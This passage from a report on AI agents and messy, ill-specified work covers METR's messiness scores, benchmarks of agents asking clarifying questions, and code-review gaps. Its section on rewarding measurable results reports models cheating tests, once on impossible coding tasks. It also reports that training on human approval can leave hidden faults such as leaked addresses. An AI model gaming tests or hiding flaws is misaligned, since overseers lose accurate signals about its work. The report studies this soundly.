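| Uncertain, changing environments | Cardboard may run short during the talks, or the representative may be bluffing | reacting counterparties, poor feedback |
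| Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals | Price matters most until a delivery is late | unclear goals |
| Loops of action and feedback | Each email changes what the buyer knows | poor feedback, reacting counterparties |
| Time stress | The contract ends on Friday | none |
| High stakes | Without boxes the factory can't ship | actions that cannot be undone, in part |
| Several players | The manager, the buyer, the warehouse and the supplier all have a say | reacting counterparties, in part |
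| Organizational goals and norms | The company never drops a supplier without notice | tacit knowledge, if nobody wrote it down |

Orasanu and Connolly didn't treat loops of action and feedback as purely a problem. A doctor may prescribe a drug partly to find out which disease the patient has, so an early mistake can provide information that corrects the next step. Loops cause trouble when results are only loosely connected to actions and nobody can tell what caused what. (When experience of this kind produces real expertise is a matter for the section on feedback.)

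They acknowledged that the list isn't a strict definition, that few settings have all eight features at their worst, and that some of the features overlap with an earlier list for teaching critical thinking. The eight come from what a group of field researchers kept running into, not from a statistical analysis of a sample of jobs. That is a good reason to take them seriously, but not to think there are exactly eight.

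### Work as imagined and work as done

Ergonomists have names for the two sides of the gap Klein found between textbook accounts and what firefighters do. "Work as imagined" is the job as managers, designers and manuals describe it, and "work as done" is what people actually do. Workers adjust procedures to deal with missing parts, late colleagues and cases the manual doesn't cover. Trade unions have long used this gap by having members "work to rule", which means following the written procedures exactly and usually lowers output.

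Even a worker's own account can be work as imagined. Annett recalls an industrial task in which skilled operators had to make an important decision but weren't clear about which cues they were using. The analysts ran an experiment, blocking one source of information at a time, and found that the operators were unknowingly relying on the sound of the machinery, not the sight of the product.

Anyone automating that job from the manual, or from an interview, would probably have installed a camera. The machine would then have lacked the information that made the human good at the job, and its designers would have had no idea why it failed. The case also casts some doubt on Klein's evidence, which consisted of what commanders reported doing. They may have been right, but operators who were just as skilled were wrong about themselves. (How researchers interview experts to recover knowledge of this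 sort belongs to the section on knowledge that is not written down.)

Annett recommends using several independent sources, such as direct observation, accident records and interviews, and then showing the finished breakdown to the people who do the work. Some of them then realize that events don't always happen in the usual order, or that something could go wrong even though it never has.

### Difficult for whom?

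The economists' schemes treat "negotiating with suppliers" as one kind of task, but an ergonomist would see several. Choosing among the ten written offers has almost none of the features in the table, while a month of haggling with one supplier has nearly all of them. Raters lose this context when they score an activity once for the whole economy. Research on AI and work has begun to borrow the idea of task complexity. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of studies of generative AI, grades tasks by complexity, partly by how much a failure in one step ruins the rest, and notes that AI can handle some nonroutine tasks if their goals are clear.

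These measures were nevertheless designed with people in mind. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, distinguish complexity, which belongs to the task and the situation, from difficulty, which is how a particular person experiences them. They used data on 294 university students who tried to bring the outputs of four simulated systems to a target by changing the inputs. The total number of variables or relationships was a poor measure of a task's complexity. The largest number of influences on any single output was more promising, because a person has to think about those together. Someone who already knows the system can group several influences into one familiar pattern, which makes the same task less difficult.

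Computers have different limits from people. They don't get exhausted under time stress, and they can keep far more than a handful of cues available at once. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reports that more complex tasks seem less suitable for full automation. That can't be true of every kind of complexity. The Navier–Stokes proof, with its thousands of agents writing to each other, must have had enormous component and coordinative complexity, but the problem never changed while they worked on it.

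Orasanu and Connolly had already noticed that different things are hard for people and for machines. In studies that required combining a lot of data into a prediction, such as how a college applicant would do, experts did little better than novices, and a mathematical formula usually outperformed the experts. Experts were better at reading ambiguous signs in a field they knew. For example, experienced nurses in newborn intensive care could recognize a life-threatening infection 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests confirmed it.

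The nurses' skill was probably the hardest kind to automate in 1993. It could become easier to automate if someone records what the nurses were looking at, because the later tests could confirm infections the way biopsies confirm skin cancer. The buyer who haggles with the box supplier for a month may be using a much more ordinary skill, but no comparable test shows whether the deal was good.

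## Sixteen messiness factors scored on AI benchmark tasks

Unlike ergonomists, who developed their measures of complexity by studying people, METR's researchers started from the failures of AI agents. They already had a set of tasks and a record of how often each agent succeeded at them. They turned their suspicions about why the agents failed into a checklist of sixteen factors, gave each task a messiness score, and checked whether agents failed more often on tasks with higher scores. Kwa and colleagues published the results in March 2025 and later revised them to include newer models.

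### The checklist

The suspicion came from reading agent transcripts. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, agents had to work out a hidden function when every probe was costly, and they often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. In another task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed and opened the file only after an error. When agents had to read a file in an unknown encoding (the scheme that turns stored bytes into letters), even the best ones tried one encoding after another. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the simple command that identifies the encoding.

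They then listed features that they thought were more common in real work than in METR's tasks and that they expected to affect agents' performance. The table's second column is an interpretation, since they didn't sort the factors by component.

| A task gets a point if... | Component of messiness |
|---|---|
| a program can't do all of the scoring | unclear goals |
| a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for the obvious purpose, and the scoring checks for this | unclear goals |
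| the instructions leave out part of how the scoring works, so the best course of action is uncertain | unclear goals |
| the agent can't easily tell whether its own action caused an effect | poor feedback |
| the task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score along the way | poor feedback |
| an opponent, human or program, will exploit the agent's weak moves | reacting counterparties |
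| the agent has to find out things it couldn't have known beforehand | tacit knowledge, in part |
| the agent has to ration something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses | actions that cannot be undone |
| the agent can't easily return the task to its starting state | actions that cannot be undone |
| a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the work | actions that cannot be undone |
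| the surroundings change in important ways even if the agent does nothing | actions that cannot be undone, in part |
| it comes from real life or represents a real job, and nobody has simplified it | none |
| the agent has to coordinate with others in real time, or run several processes at once | none |
| the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a tool | none |
| the agent has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks | none |
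| an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | none |

Tacit knowledge barely appears. The nearest factor covers facts that an agent can discover by looking, such as how an unfamiliar system behaves, whereas a buyer's memory of how the box supplier behaved two winters ago isn't anywhere the agent could look. (How much slower outsiders were than the maintainers of METR's own code is a matter for the section on knowledge that is not written down.)

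Two METR contractors and one researcher marked each factor as present or absent in 97 tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, and in a few eight-hour machine learning projects. They skipped the 66 tasks that take less than a minute. The messiness score is the number of factors present, so facing a ruthless opponent counts as much as needing to write a small tool.

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. The furniture maker's ten written offers would get perhaps one point, because it is a real job. The negotiation with the supplier would get eleven or twelve. The supplier can exploit a careless offer, a sent email can't be taken back, and "a better deal" doesn't specify how the manager will judge the result. Most of the other factors in the table apply too.

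Some of the messiness points were hardly available in METR's tasks, because a program graded every task and none involved dealing with another autonomous agent. The closest thing to an opponent was in five tasks about writing code that could withstand an adversary. The scores are therefore very weak evidence about messiness that comes from counterparties.

### Success beyond what length predicts

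The messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few of the short ones score high. Comparing raw success on messy and tidy tasks would therefore partly compare long tasks with short ones. To get around this, Kwa and colleagues first worked out how well an agent should do on a task given only its length. The time-horizon formula supplies that prediction. With the logistic function written out, it simplifies to:

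$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ the slope. A March note by METR (2026) gives the 80% time horizon as $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta$ can be calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. Setting $\beta$ to 1 simplifies predicted success to $h/(h+t)$.

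Excess success is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

$$\text{excess success} = S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}}$$

For example, OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. One task asked for a fact buried in a folder of reports, and it took people 24 minutes. Going by length alone, o1 should succeed 39/(39 + 24) = 62% of the time. It succeeded 34% of the time, so the excess success is −28 percentage points. Something other than length probably made this task hard for o1.

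### What a point of messiness costs

When Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to excess success against messiness for the 97 tasks, each extra point of messiness went with about 8 percentage points less success. The score accounted for a quarter of the variation in excess success ($R^2 = 0.25$). The units are somewhat ambiguous because the plot's caption defines excess success as a difference, but elsewhere in the paper it is a ratio, the difference divided by predicted success. If the line used the ratio, a point of messiness would lower success by 8% of the predicted rate, or about 5 percentage points on a task like the one with the folder of reports.

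Suppose two tasks both take people 24 minutes, but one scores 2 for messiness and the other scores 6. Assume also that a task with the average score of 3.2 has zero excess success. Before adjusting for messiness, the prediction for o1 is 62% on both. If we take the difference at face value, the prediction rises by 1.2 × 8.1, or about 10 points, to 72% for the tidier task and falls by 2.8 × 8.1, or about 23 points, to 39% for the messier one.

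The same adjustments give impossible success rates on very long or very short tasks. On a six-hour task, o1's predicted success rate is 10%, and a messiness score of 6 would lower it to −13%. On a two-minute task, the predicted rate is 95%, and a score of 2 would raise it to 105%. The line shifts the rate by the same amount for a given messiness score, even when the rate is too close to 0% or 100% to move that far. Kwa and colleagues call the line an approximation, meant to show roughly how large the effect is.

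It makes more sense to adjust the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 50% to 42% multiplies the odds by about 0.72. If every point of messiness does the same at any level, the messy six-hour task goes from 10% to 4% and the tidy two-minute task from 95% to 97%, both of which are possible. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the odds are $h/t$, so one point of messiness has the same effect as making the task about 40% longer, and four points the same effect as making it nearly four times as long. METR did not make this conversion, and it depends on the rough figure of 8 points, but it shows roughly how large the effect is. Four points of messiness matter a great deal for an agent with a 39-minute time horizon, but they would matter much less on the same task if the horizon were a week.

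The length of the tasks is itself uncertain, so the unexplained three quarters isn't good evidence that messiness matters little. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If the 24-minute task really takes 72 minutes, o1's predicted success falls from 62% to 35%, a bigger change than three points of messiness would make. Averaging several people's times reduces this error, but most tasks had only a few successful human attempts. The fitted curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical record was strictly better than the real one. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the curve could fall more steeply.

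Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between two minutes and half an hour, so predictions that assume a steady rise will also be off in that range. Some of the success above prediction there must be due to error in the curve.

Still, tasks differ in ways that length doesn't capture. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if only length mattered and repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. The agents in the original study also tended to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation in excess success of about 0.4. Messiness could plausibly be part of what these tasks share, and so could whether similar problems appeared in the models' training data.

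### The gap stayed and both halves improved

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a tidier half and a messier half and tracked success rates on each. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points on both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Success rates remained lower on the messier half throughout, but the researchers saw no sign of them levelling off or rising more slowly there.

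If that pattern is general, messiness delays automation but doesn't prevent it. A rise of 40 percentage points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month. Suppose the messier half scores two points higher on messiness, which would correspond to a success rate 16 percentage points lower. Agents would then reach any given success rate on the messier half about 11 months later than on the tidier half. The two-point difference is a guess, but doubling it would still give a delay of less than two years.

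The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Because few short tasks score high, the "messier half" of the tasks under an hour is only mildly messy. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that the researchers had done the minimum work needed to establish a robust main result, and that there was too little data for some analyses of subsets. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so the gap between the two halves has to shrink once agents get most of the tidy tasks right, even if they haven't become better at handling mess.

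### Scrambled file names

The folder of reports that gave o1 trouble was part of an experiment in which METR made one existing task messier and left the rest alone. The original question began "According to the AR report" and asked how many tasks the best agent had completed. For the messier version, METR removed the report's name, replaced the folder names with random numbers, and gave the files useless names such as "final" or "my_file".

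People took 53 minutes on the scrambled version, up from 24. Under the formula, o1's success rate should have fallen from 62% to 39/(39 + 53) = 42%. Its actual success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

The reason was that the name given in the question, "AR report", didn't exactly match the report's real name, "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When the question left out the name, o1 searched more broadly and was more likely to find the right file. The name was presumably a useful clue for people, who could recognize the report when they saw "ARA report" in a list of files.

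This result comes from one task and one model. METR ran about a hundred attempts across the two versions. If it split them evenly and o1 found both versions equally hard, a gap of 16 points would still appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The cause of the gap is clearer than its size, because METR could read in the transcripts what o1 had searched for. The version that looks tidier to a person contained a name that everyone in the office would understand but that wasn't quite correct. A checklist that people fill in by looking at the task could easily miss this.

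### Which half is the real result?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same paper. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result instead of the well-known rising line, because METR itself describes the messiness factors as capturing how its tasks differ from real ones.

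The 30% success rate on the messier half of METR's tasks would have been an odd headline figure. Messier tasks are also longer on average, which explains part of the low success rate and is why METR used excess success instead. Even the messier half isn't especially close to real work, since the whole collection averages only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness. If Witkin is right that mess is what separates METR's tasks from ordinary jobs, agents at the time would have done worse than 30% on ordinary jobs of the same length. The figure also covers only models up to early 2025, when the best time horizon was under two hours.

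Most of Witkin's essay is about the human completion times. METR had about three successful human attempts per task and recruited mostly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest on a task. Witkin thinks this pay scheme encouraged everyone else to work slowly, and that inflated human times make the AI look more capable than it is. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

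Many readers told Witkin that this changes only the scale of the graph, not the speed of progress. Witkin replied that the errors are probably uneven. An expert who knew the subject might save little time on a two-minute task but hours on a long one, which would make the real trend flatter. In its January note, METR argues that even an error that grows with task length would barely change the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. METR concedes that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, which could distort the measured speedup in 2025.

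The comparison of tidy and messy tasks mostly doesn't depend on the disputed human times. Success on the short tasks rose by 40 points in both the tidy and the messy half, and METR needed human times only to decide which tasks counted as short.

Witkin's point about training data is a more serious problem for that comparison. Of the 35 groups of tasks that Witkin could identify, eleven had solutions on the public internet, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Models may have memorized some of the answers. If tidy tasks such as competition puzzles are more likely to have published solutions, memorization would make the tidy half look easier and would explain part of the 8-point effect. Nobody has checked this task by task.

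Kwa and colleagues point out what may be the biggest problem with their list of factors. They chose the factors partly because they thought models were bad at them, so the list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". Models do perform worse on tasks with more of these factors, but that result is partly built into the list. Other models may struggle with different factors, and Kwa and colleagues warned that adjustments based on theirs would work less well for much older or much newer models.

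One weakness on the list already seems to have faded. In 2025, finding a hidden function with costly probes was one of the hardest tasks for agents relative to its length. In METR's March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one such task, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 83% of the time.

### A second attempt with newer models

In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's data tried again with four newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. This time an AI, GPT-5.4, did the rating. It worked inside each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and marked about 25 yes-or-no factors. Several resemble METR's, such as whether the agent can easily check its own score and whether it can recover from any mistake. Others were new, such as whether the task resembles what developers probably train models on and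 whether known methods are enough to solve it.

The researcher again took the difference between actual and predicted success, averaged it over the four models, and measured its relation to each factor in three ways. The three factors the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect went in the wrong direction. In the larger set, the only factor with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether known methods were enough, and it was barely significant on only one of the three measures.

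The researcher didn't conclude that the factors are irrelevant, and gave several reasons for doubt:

- METR's tasks are all software problems that a program can score, so they may not vary enough for the factors to matter much. (The section on feedback describes a large gap on software tasks that are easy to check.)
- GPT-5.4 had to judge some vaguely worded factors, without seeing model solutions, and the researcher checked only a few of its ratings.
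- A yes-or-no answer is crude for something like "requires a new idea".
- METR gives a zero when a model cheats, even if the model could have solved the task honestly.
- Some tasks rely on websites that have changed since people did them.
- The human times and the fitted curve add noise of their own.

It is also possible that several factors matter and overlap in ways that this kind of analysis can't pull apart.

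The second result contradicts the first less than it seems to. METR added sixteen factors into one score, and weak effects can add up to something visible even if none stands out alone. The researcher tested the factors separately, along with a few combinations, and widened the margins of error to allow for the number of tests, which makes a weak effect even harder to see. There is also less variation to explain in the newer models' results. METR's curve gives Opus 4.6 at least an 80% chance of success on tasks that take people up to an hour, so its results on short tasks can't vary much. Repeating the test with agents from late 2026 would require new tasks, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the present ones.

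But the null result is evidence against the idea that anyone can tell whether an AI will fail at a task by going through a checklist. The 8-point figure shouldn't be used to predict how a current model will do, because it came from older models, the raters worked for the organization that had picked the factors, and the list was weighted toward those models' weaknesses.

The researcher still believed that models are much better at some kinds of task than others. From reading transcripts, the researcher guessed that models do best on tasks close to what developers have trained them on, and on tasks where they can start with a poor solution and improve it a little at a time. Improving a solution this way depends on getting feedback after each small change, which a buyer who gets one reply a week from a box supplier doesn't have.

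## Goals that are unclear or unstated

Improving a solution a little at a time works only if the agent can tell which changes are improvements. Often it can't, because whoever set the task didn't say what counts as better or hasn't worked it out yet.

Suppose the manager at the furniture maker asks an agent to build a web form where customers can report damaged furniture. That request can be unclear in four ways:

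| What is unclear | In the web form | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details | Which department receives the reports | The manager, in one line |
| Unstated standards | The form has to work on a phone and keep customers' addresses private | Anyone who builds web forms for a living |
| Conflicting goals | Customers prefer a short form, but a long one gives better evidence against the box supplier | Sales and purchasing, if they can agree |
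| Goals discovered from a draft | On trying the form, the manager realizes it should ask for the batch number on the box | Nobody, until there is a form to try |

Somebody already knows the missing details and unstated standards when the work begins. When goals conflict, people know what they want but not how much of one goal they would give up for another.

### When nobody has the answer yet

Two articles from 1973 disagree about how serious a problem unclear goals are. One, by the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon, is about ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Designing a house has neither. The architect starts with a few wishes from the client and makes a sketch, and each decision brings up requirements that nobody had mentioned. At any moment the architect is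 working on a small, fairly well-structured problem, even though nobody could have written down the whole problem at the start. Simon thought the line between the two kinds of problem was vague, and saw no reason to think that programs would need fundamentally new ideas to solve ill-structured ones.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called problems such as urban poverty "wicked", as opposed to "tame" ones such as a chess problem. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because every description of it already favors some solution. Someone who sees poverty as a lack of skills will lean toward training programs, while someone who blames the regional economy will lean toward investment. Planners never finally solve the problem, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. People with different interests will judge the result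 differently, and no test can show which of them is right.

The batch number on the web form is the kind of problem Simon described. The agent shows the manager a draft, the manager complains, and they probably agree on a version within an afternoon. The length of the form may be closer to the kind Rittel and Webber described. If sales wants three questions and purchasing wants fifteen, no draft will reveal the correct number, and somebody with authority has to choose. An agent that builds a form with nine questions has made that choice itself, probably without mentioning it.

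### The guess and the rule for asking

One test task in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) requires counting the "quick pit stops" in a motor racing database, but doesn't specify how quick. If an agent picks a cutoff, say 25 seconds, the database will return a number without an error message, because the query is valid. If the agent then ranks the teams by that number and writes a report about the ranking, the guess is hidden in a calculation that the reader has no reason to check. Each step relies on the previous ones, so a wrong guess affects more of the work the longer the agent continues.

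It makes sense to ask a question when

$$q \times R > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the guess is wrong, $R$ is the cost of redoing the work and $c$ is the cost of the question. Say the agent is 80% sure, a wrong guess means five hours of rework, and the question takes 15 minutes of somebody's time. Guessing costs 0.2 × 5 hours, or one hour on average, so the agent should ask. It should keep asking until it is more than 95% sure, since 5% of five hours is 15 minutes.

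The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates $q$. If the agent is 98% sure of its guess but is really right 80% of the time, it expects to lose only six minutes by guessing and doesn't ask. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of gaps grows. With five independent gaps and an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, the agent gets all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

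It also matters whose hours $R$ counts. If the agent can redo the form in ten minutes and the manager would notice the mistake at a glance, a wrong guess means about ten minutes of waiting. The expected loss is then two minutes, so a 15-minute question isn't worth asking. As agents get faster, they should probably ask less about choices where a mistake would be easy to spot, and save their questions for those where nobody would notice one.

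A question isn't worth asking if every answer leads to the same result. *CONTRA* (2026) uses this to filter questions for coding agents. The system writes a program for each possible answer, runs the programs, and keeps the question only if they behave differently. The rule also assumes that somebody has the answer. When the manager discovers the goal only by trying a draft, the draft has to serve as the question, and $c$ is the work of making it and having the manager try it.

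### Taking information away

The simplest way to test an agent on unclear goals is to delete part of a clear one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this with an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human's without knowing which was which. In the main test, these professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified and 8% as too vague.

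In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed hints about where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. The experiment covered only GPT-5, so we don't know how professionals would have done with the same short prompts. The experiment also combined missing details with unstated standards, and GPT-5 had no way to get clarification.

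*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 reports of software problems with details removed, and let them question an AI model that had the full report. The agents didn't ask anything unless the prompt told them to, and most models were bad at telling a complete report from an incomplete one. When agents were required to ask, success rose by up to 74% compared with guessing.

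Trinh and colleagues made the test harder by hiding three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, but nothing forced them to. On the database tasks:

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to decide whether to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
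| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |

An agent that catches each gap 61% of the time will catch all four gaps in only about 14% of attempts, so even fairly good judgment produces a low score. These success rates allow three attempts per task. No model got above 10% on the programming tasks.

The drop is this large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. The simulated colleague was also unhelpful, answering "irrelevant question" unless a question targeted one of the planted gaps. A real colleague might have guessed what the agent was trying to find out.

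Asking every question at the start wouldn't have worked. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most gaps become visible only once the work is under way, and by then the agent may already have built on a guess.

Developers can train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking about real gaps without asking too much, and both its questions and its success rate improved, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. Another training method, *CLEAT* (2026), produced an agent that asked about 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly 84% of the time whether it needed to ask. Agents seem trainable to handle missing details, provided that the training can include a simulated colleague who has the answers in a file.

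### Simulated clients

The newest tests are designed to reproduce a whole job. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. One AI model plays the client and has the complete requirements, while another checks the client's replies for accuracy. The agent can ask any number of questions, then builds the software without further help, and the software must pass every test.

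OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. So it failed a quarter of the jobs because it couldn't build the software, and roughly another quarter because its questions didn't uncover everything it needed. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking. Depending on the model, agents also misunderstood 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

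Agents can miss unstated requirements even when they have a client to ask. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), agents built a customer-service agent from a company's handbooks, emails and call transcripts. In some tasks, these records omitted facts that a simulated client would reveal if asked. The conversation was largely up to the agents, who told the client almost nothing and missed requirements that a single question would have revealed. The best setup, which used Claude Opus 5, produced customer-service agents that handled 23.9% of simulated customer conversations correctly, against 82.2% for a version written by experts. Failing to ask explains only part of this gap, because the agents also searched the records by keyword instead of reading them and settled for the first design that ran.

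Li and colleagues had explicitly told agents to clarify the important details. The contrast suggests that agents in late 2026 are decent at asking when told to but still rarely ask on their own, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

Both tests are mostly about missing details. Li and colleagues left out design work that was hard to grade objectively, and used only the final requirement where the real client had changed their mind. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a goal discovered from a draft. Its simulated user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's code, and gradually reveals the requirements over about seven messages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks when it had all the requirements up front and 27% when they were revealed gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%.

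When Raghavendra and colleagues had a model classify the agents' failures, about a third of the labels were for technical bugs, another third were for requirements that the user had mentioned and the agent then forgot, and only 14% were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions. Some of the agents' first plans already covered more than 80% of the hidden requirements, according to another AI model, which may have scored them too high. One model, Kimi K2.6, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user had finished explaining. The simulated user had the full list of requirements from the start and never regretted an earlier request, so a human client who discovers the goal along the way is even harder to work for.

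Many of these tests with simulated users descend from τ-bench, in which an AI model plays an airline or retail customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent being tested succeeds if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the necessary information. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or don't have a single correct answer, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

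*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more polite, gave their information up front, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the job easier, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93. The simulators also showed little real uncertainty, which matters most here, because they worked from a complete brief.

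### Standards that nobody mentions

Unstated standards are hard to test with a simulated client because the agent doesn't know there is anything to ask about, and the client assumes the standard is obvious. These standards show up when people who know the trade review work that has already passed an automatic check.

In August 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged into the project as written. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main functionality wrong. METR estimated that changes like these would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the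 time the original developers had needed for the whole job. The instructions didn't state most of these standards, but a new contributor would have picked them up from the surrounding code.

METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used more models and better judges. Four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench coding benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, some for style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

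Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the scores based on maintainers' decisions were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones.

It's unclear whether the gap between the maintainers' scores and the automatic scores is growing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release. METR also doesn't think the gap shows a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human developers can usually revise their work.

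The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scores are out of date, though much newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in November 2026. Telling a model about the standard can help a lot. In the GDPval study, over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Prompting it to look at its files before submitting them eliminated the squares, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

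### Rewarding the part that can be measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying for results can make work worse when an employer wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. A school, for example, can measure test scores but not whether a teacher makes children curious.

Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week and doesn't care how the time is divided. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, every hour spent encouraging curiosity costs the teacher money, so all 40 hours go to test preparation, however small the bonus. With a flat salary, the teacher has no reason to refuse a 20–20 split. If the value of the teaching is the hours spent on test preparation multiplied by the hours spent on curiosity, it is 20 × 20 = 400 with the flat salary and 40 × 0 = 0 with the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an essential part of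 a job can't be measured, the best contract may contain no bonus at all, even if the rest can be measured perfectly.

Reinforcement learning against tests rewards only what the tests measure, so it doesn't reward readable code or good documentation. If an awkward workaround passes one more test, training will favor the workaround. In extreme cases the model tries to cheat the tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that Claude Opus 4.7 did this 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly.

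The comparison with the teacher is imperfect, because a model has no fixed number of hours to divide and doesn't dislike work. It can often write clear code that also passes the tests, so training against tests may leave the unmeasured qualities roughly where earlier training put them. METR's reviews provide some evidence of this. In the 2025 study, poor documentation and formatting were about as common in the changes that passed the tests as in those that failed, although only four had passed. In the later study, most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure.

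AI developers can't easily stop rewarding models for measured results, because they would have to give up the training method behind much of their recent progress. They can instead try to measure more of the job by having people or other AI models grade the parts that tests miss. METR thinks the gap may not last if AI graders turn out to be good at this.

Whether that works depends on what the graders can see. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish tasks that are merely hard to define from those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognize one reliably, so their approval is a good training signal. Where their judgment is flawed, training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they're least likely to catch. The manager can see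 whether the web form is ugly or asks for the wrong thing, but probably can't see that it exposes customers' addresses. An agent trained on the manager's approval would learn to make attractive forms, and could keep leaking addresses until a customer complained.

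## Feedback that is slow, costly, noisy or missing

When a customer complains that the web form exposed their address, the furniture maker finally gets feedback on the agent's work, but it comes months late and covers only one of the form's faults. Feedback is any information about how good a piece of work is, and it can fall short in four ways:

- Slow feedback arrives long after the work. The furniture maker learns about thin cardboard when scratched tables come back.
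- Costly feedback uses up money, materials or somebody's time. To find out whether a new box protects a table, someone has to pack a table in it and drop it.
- Noisy feedback depends partly on luck. A good box can fail because a driver threw it off a truck.
- Missing feedback never arrives. Nobody tells the buyer the lowest price that the supplier would have accepted.

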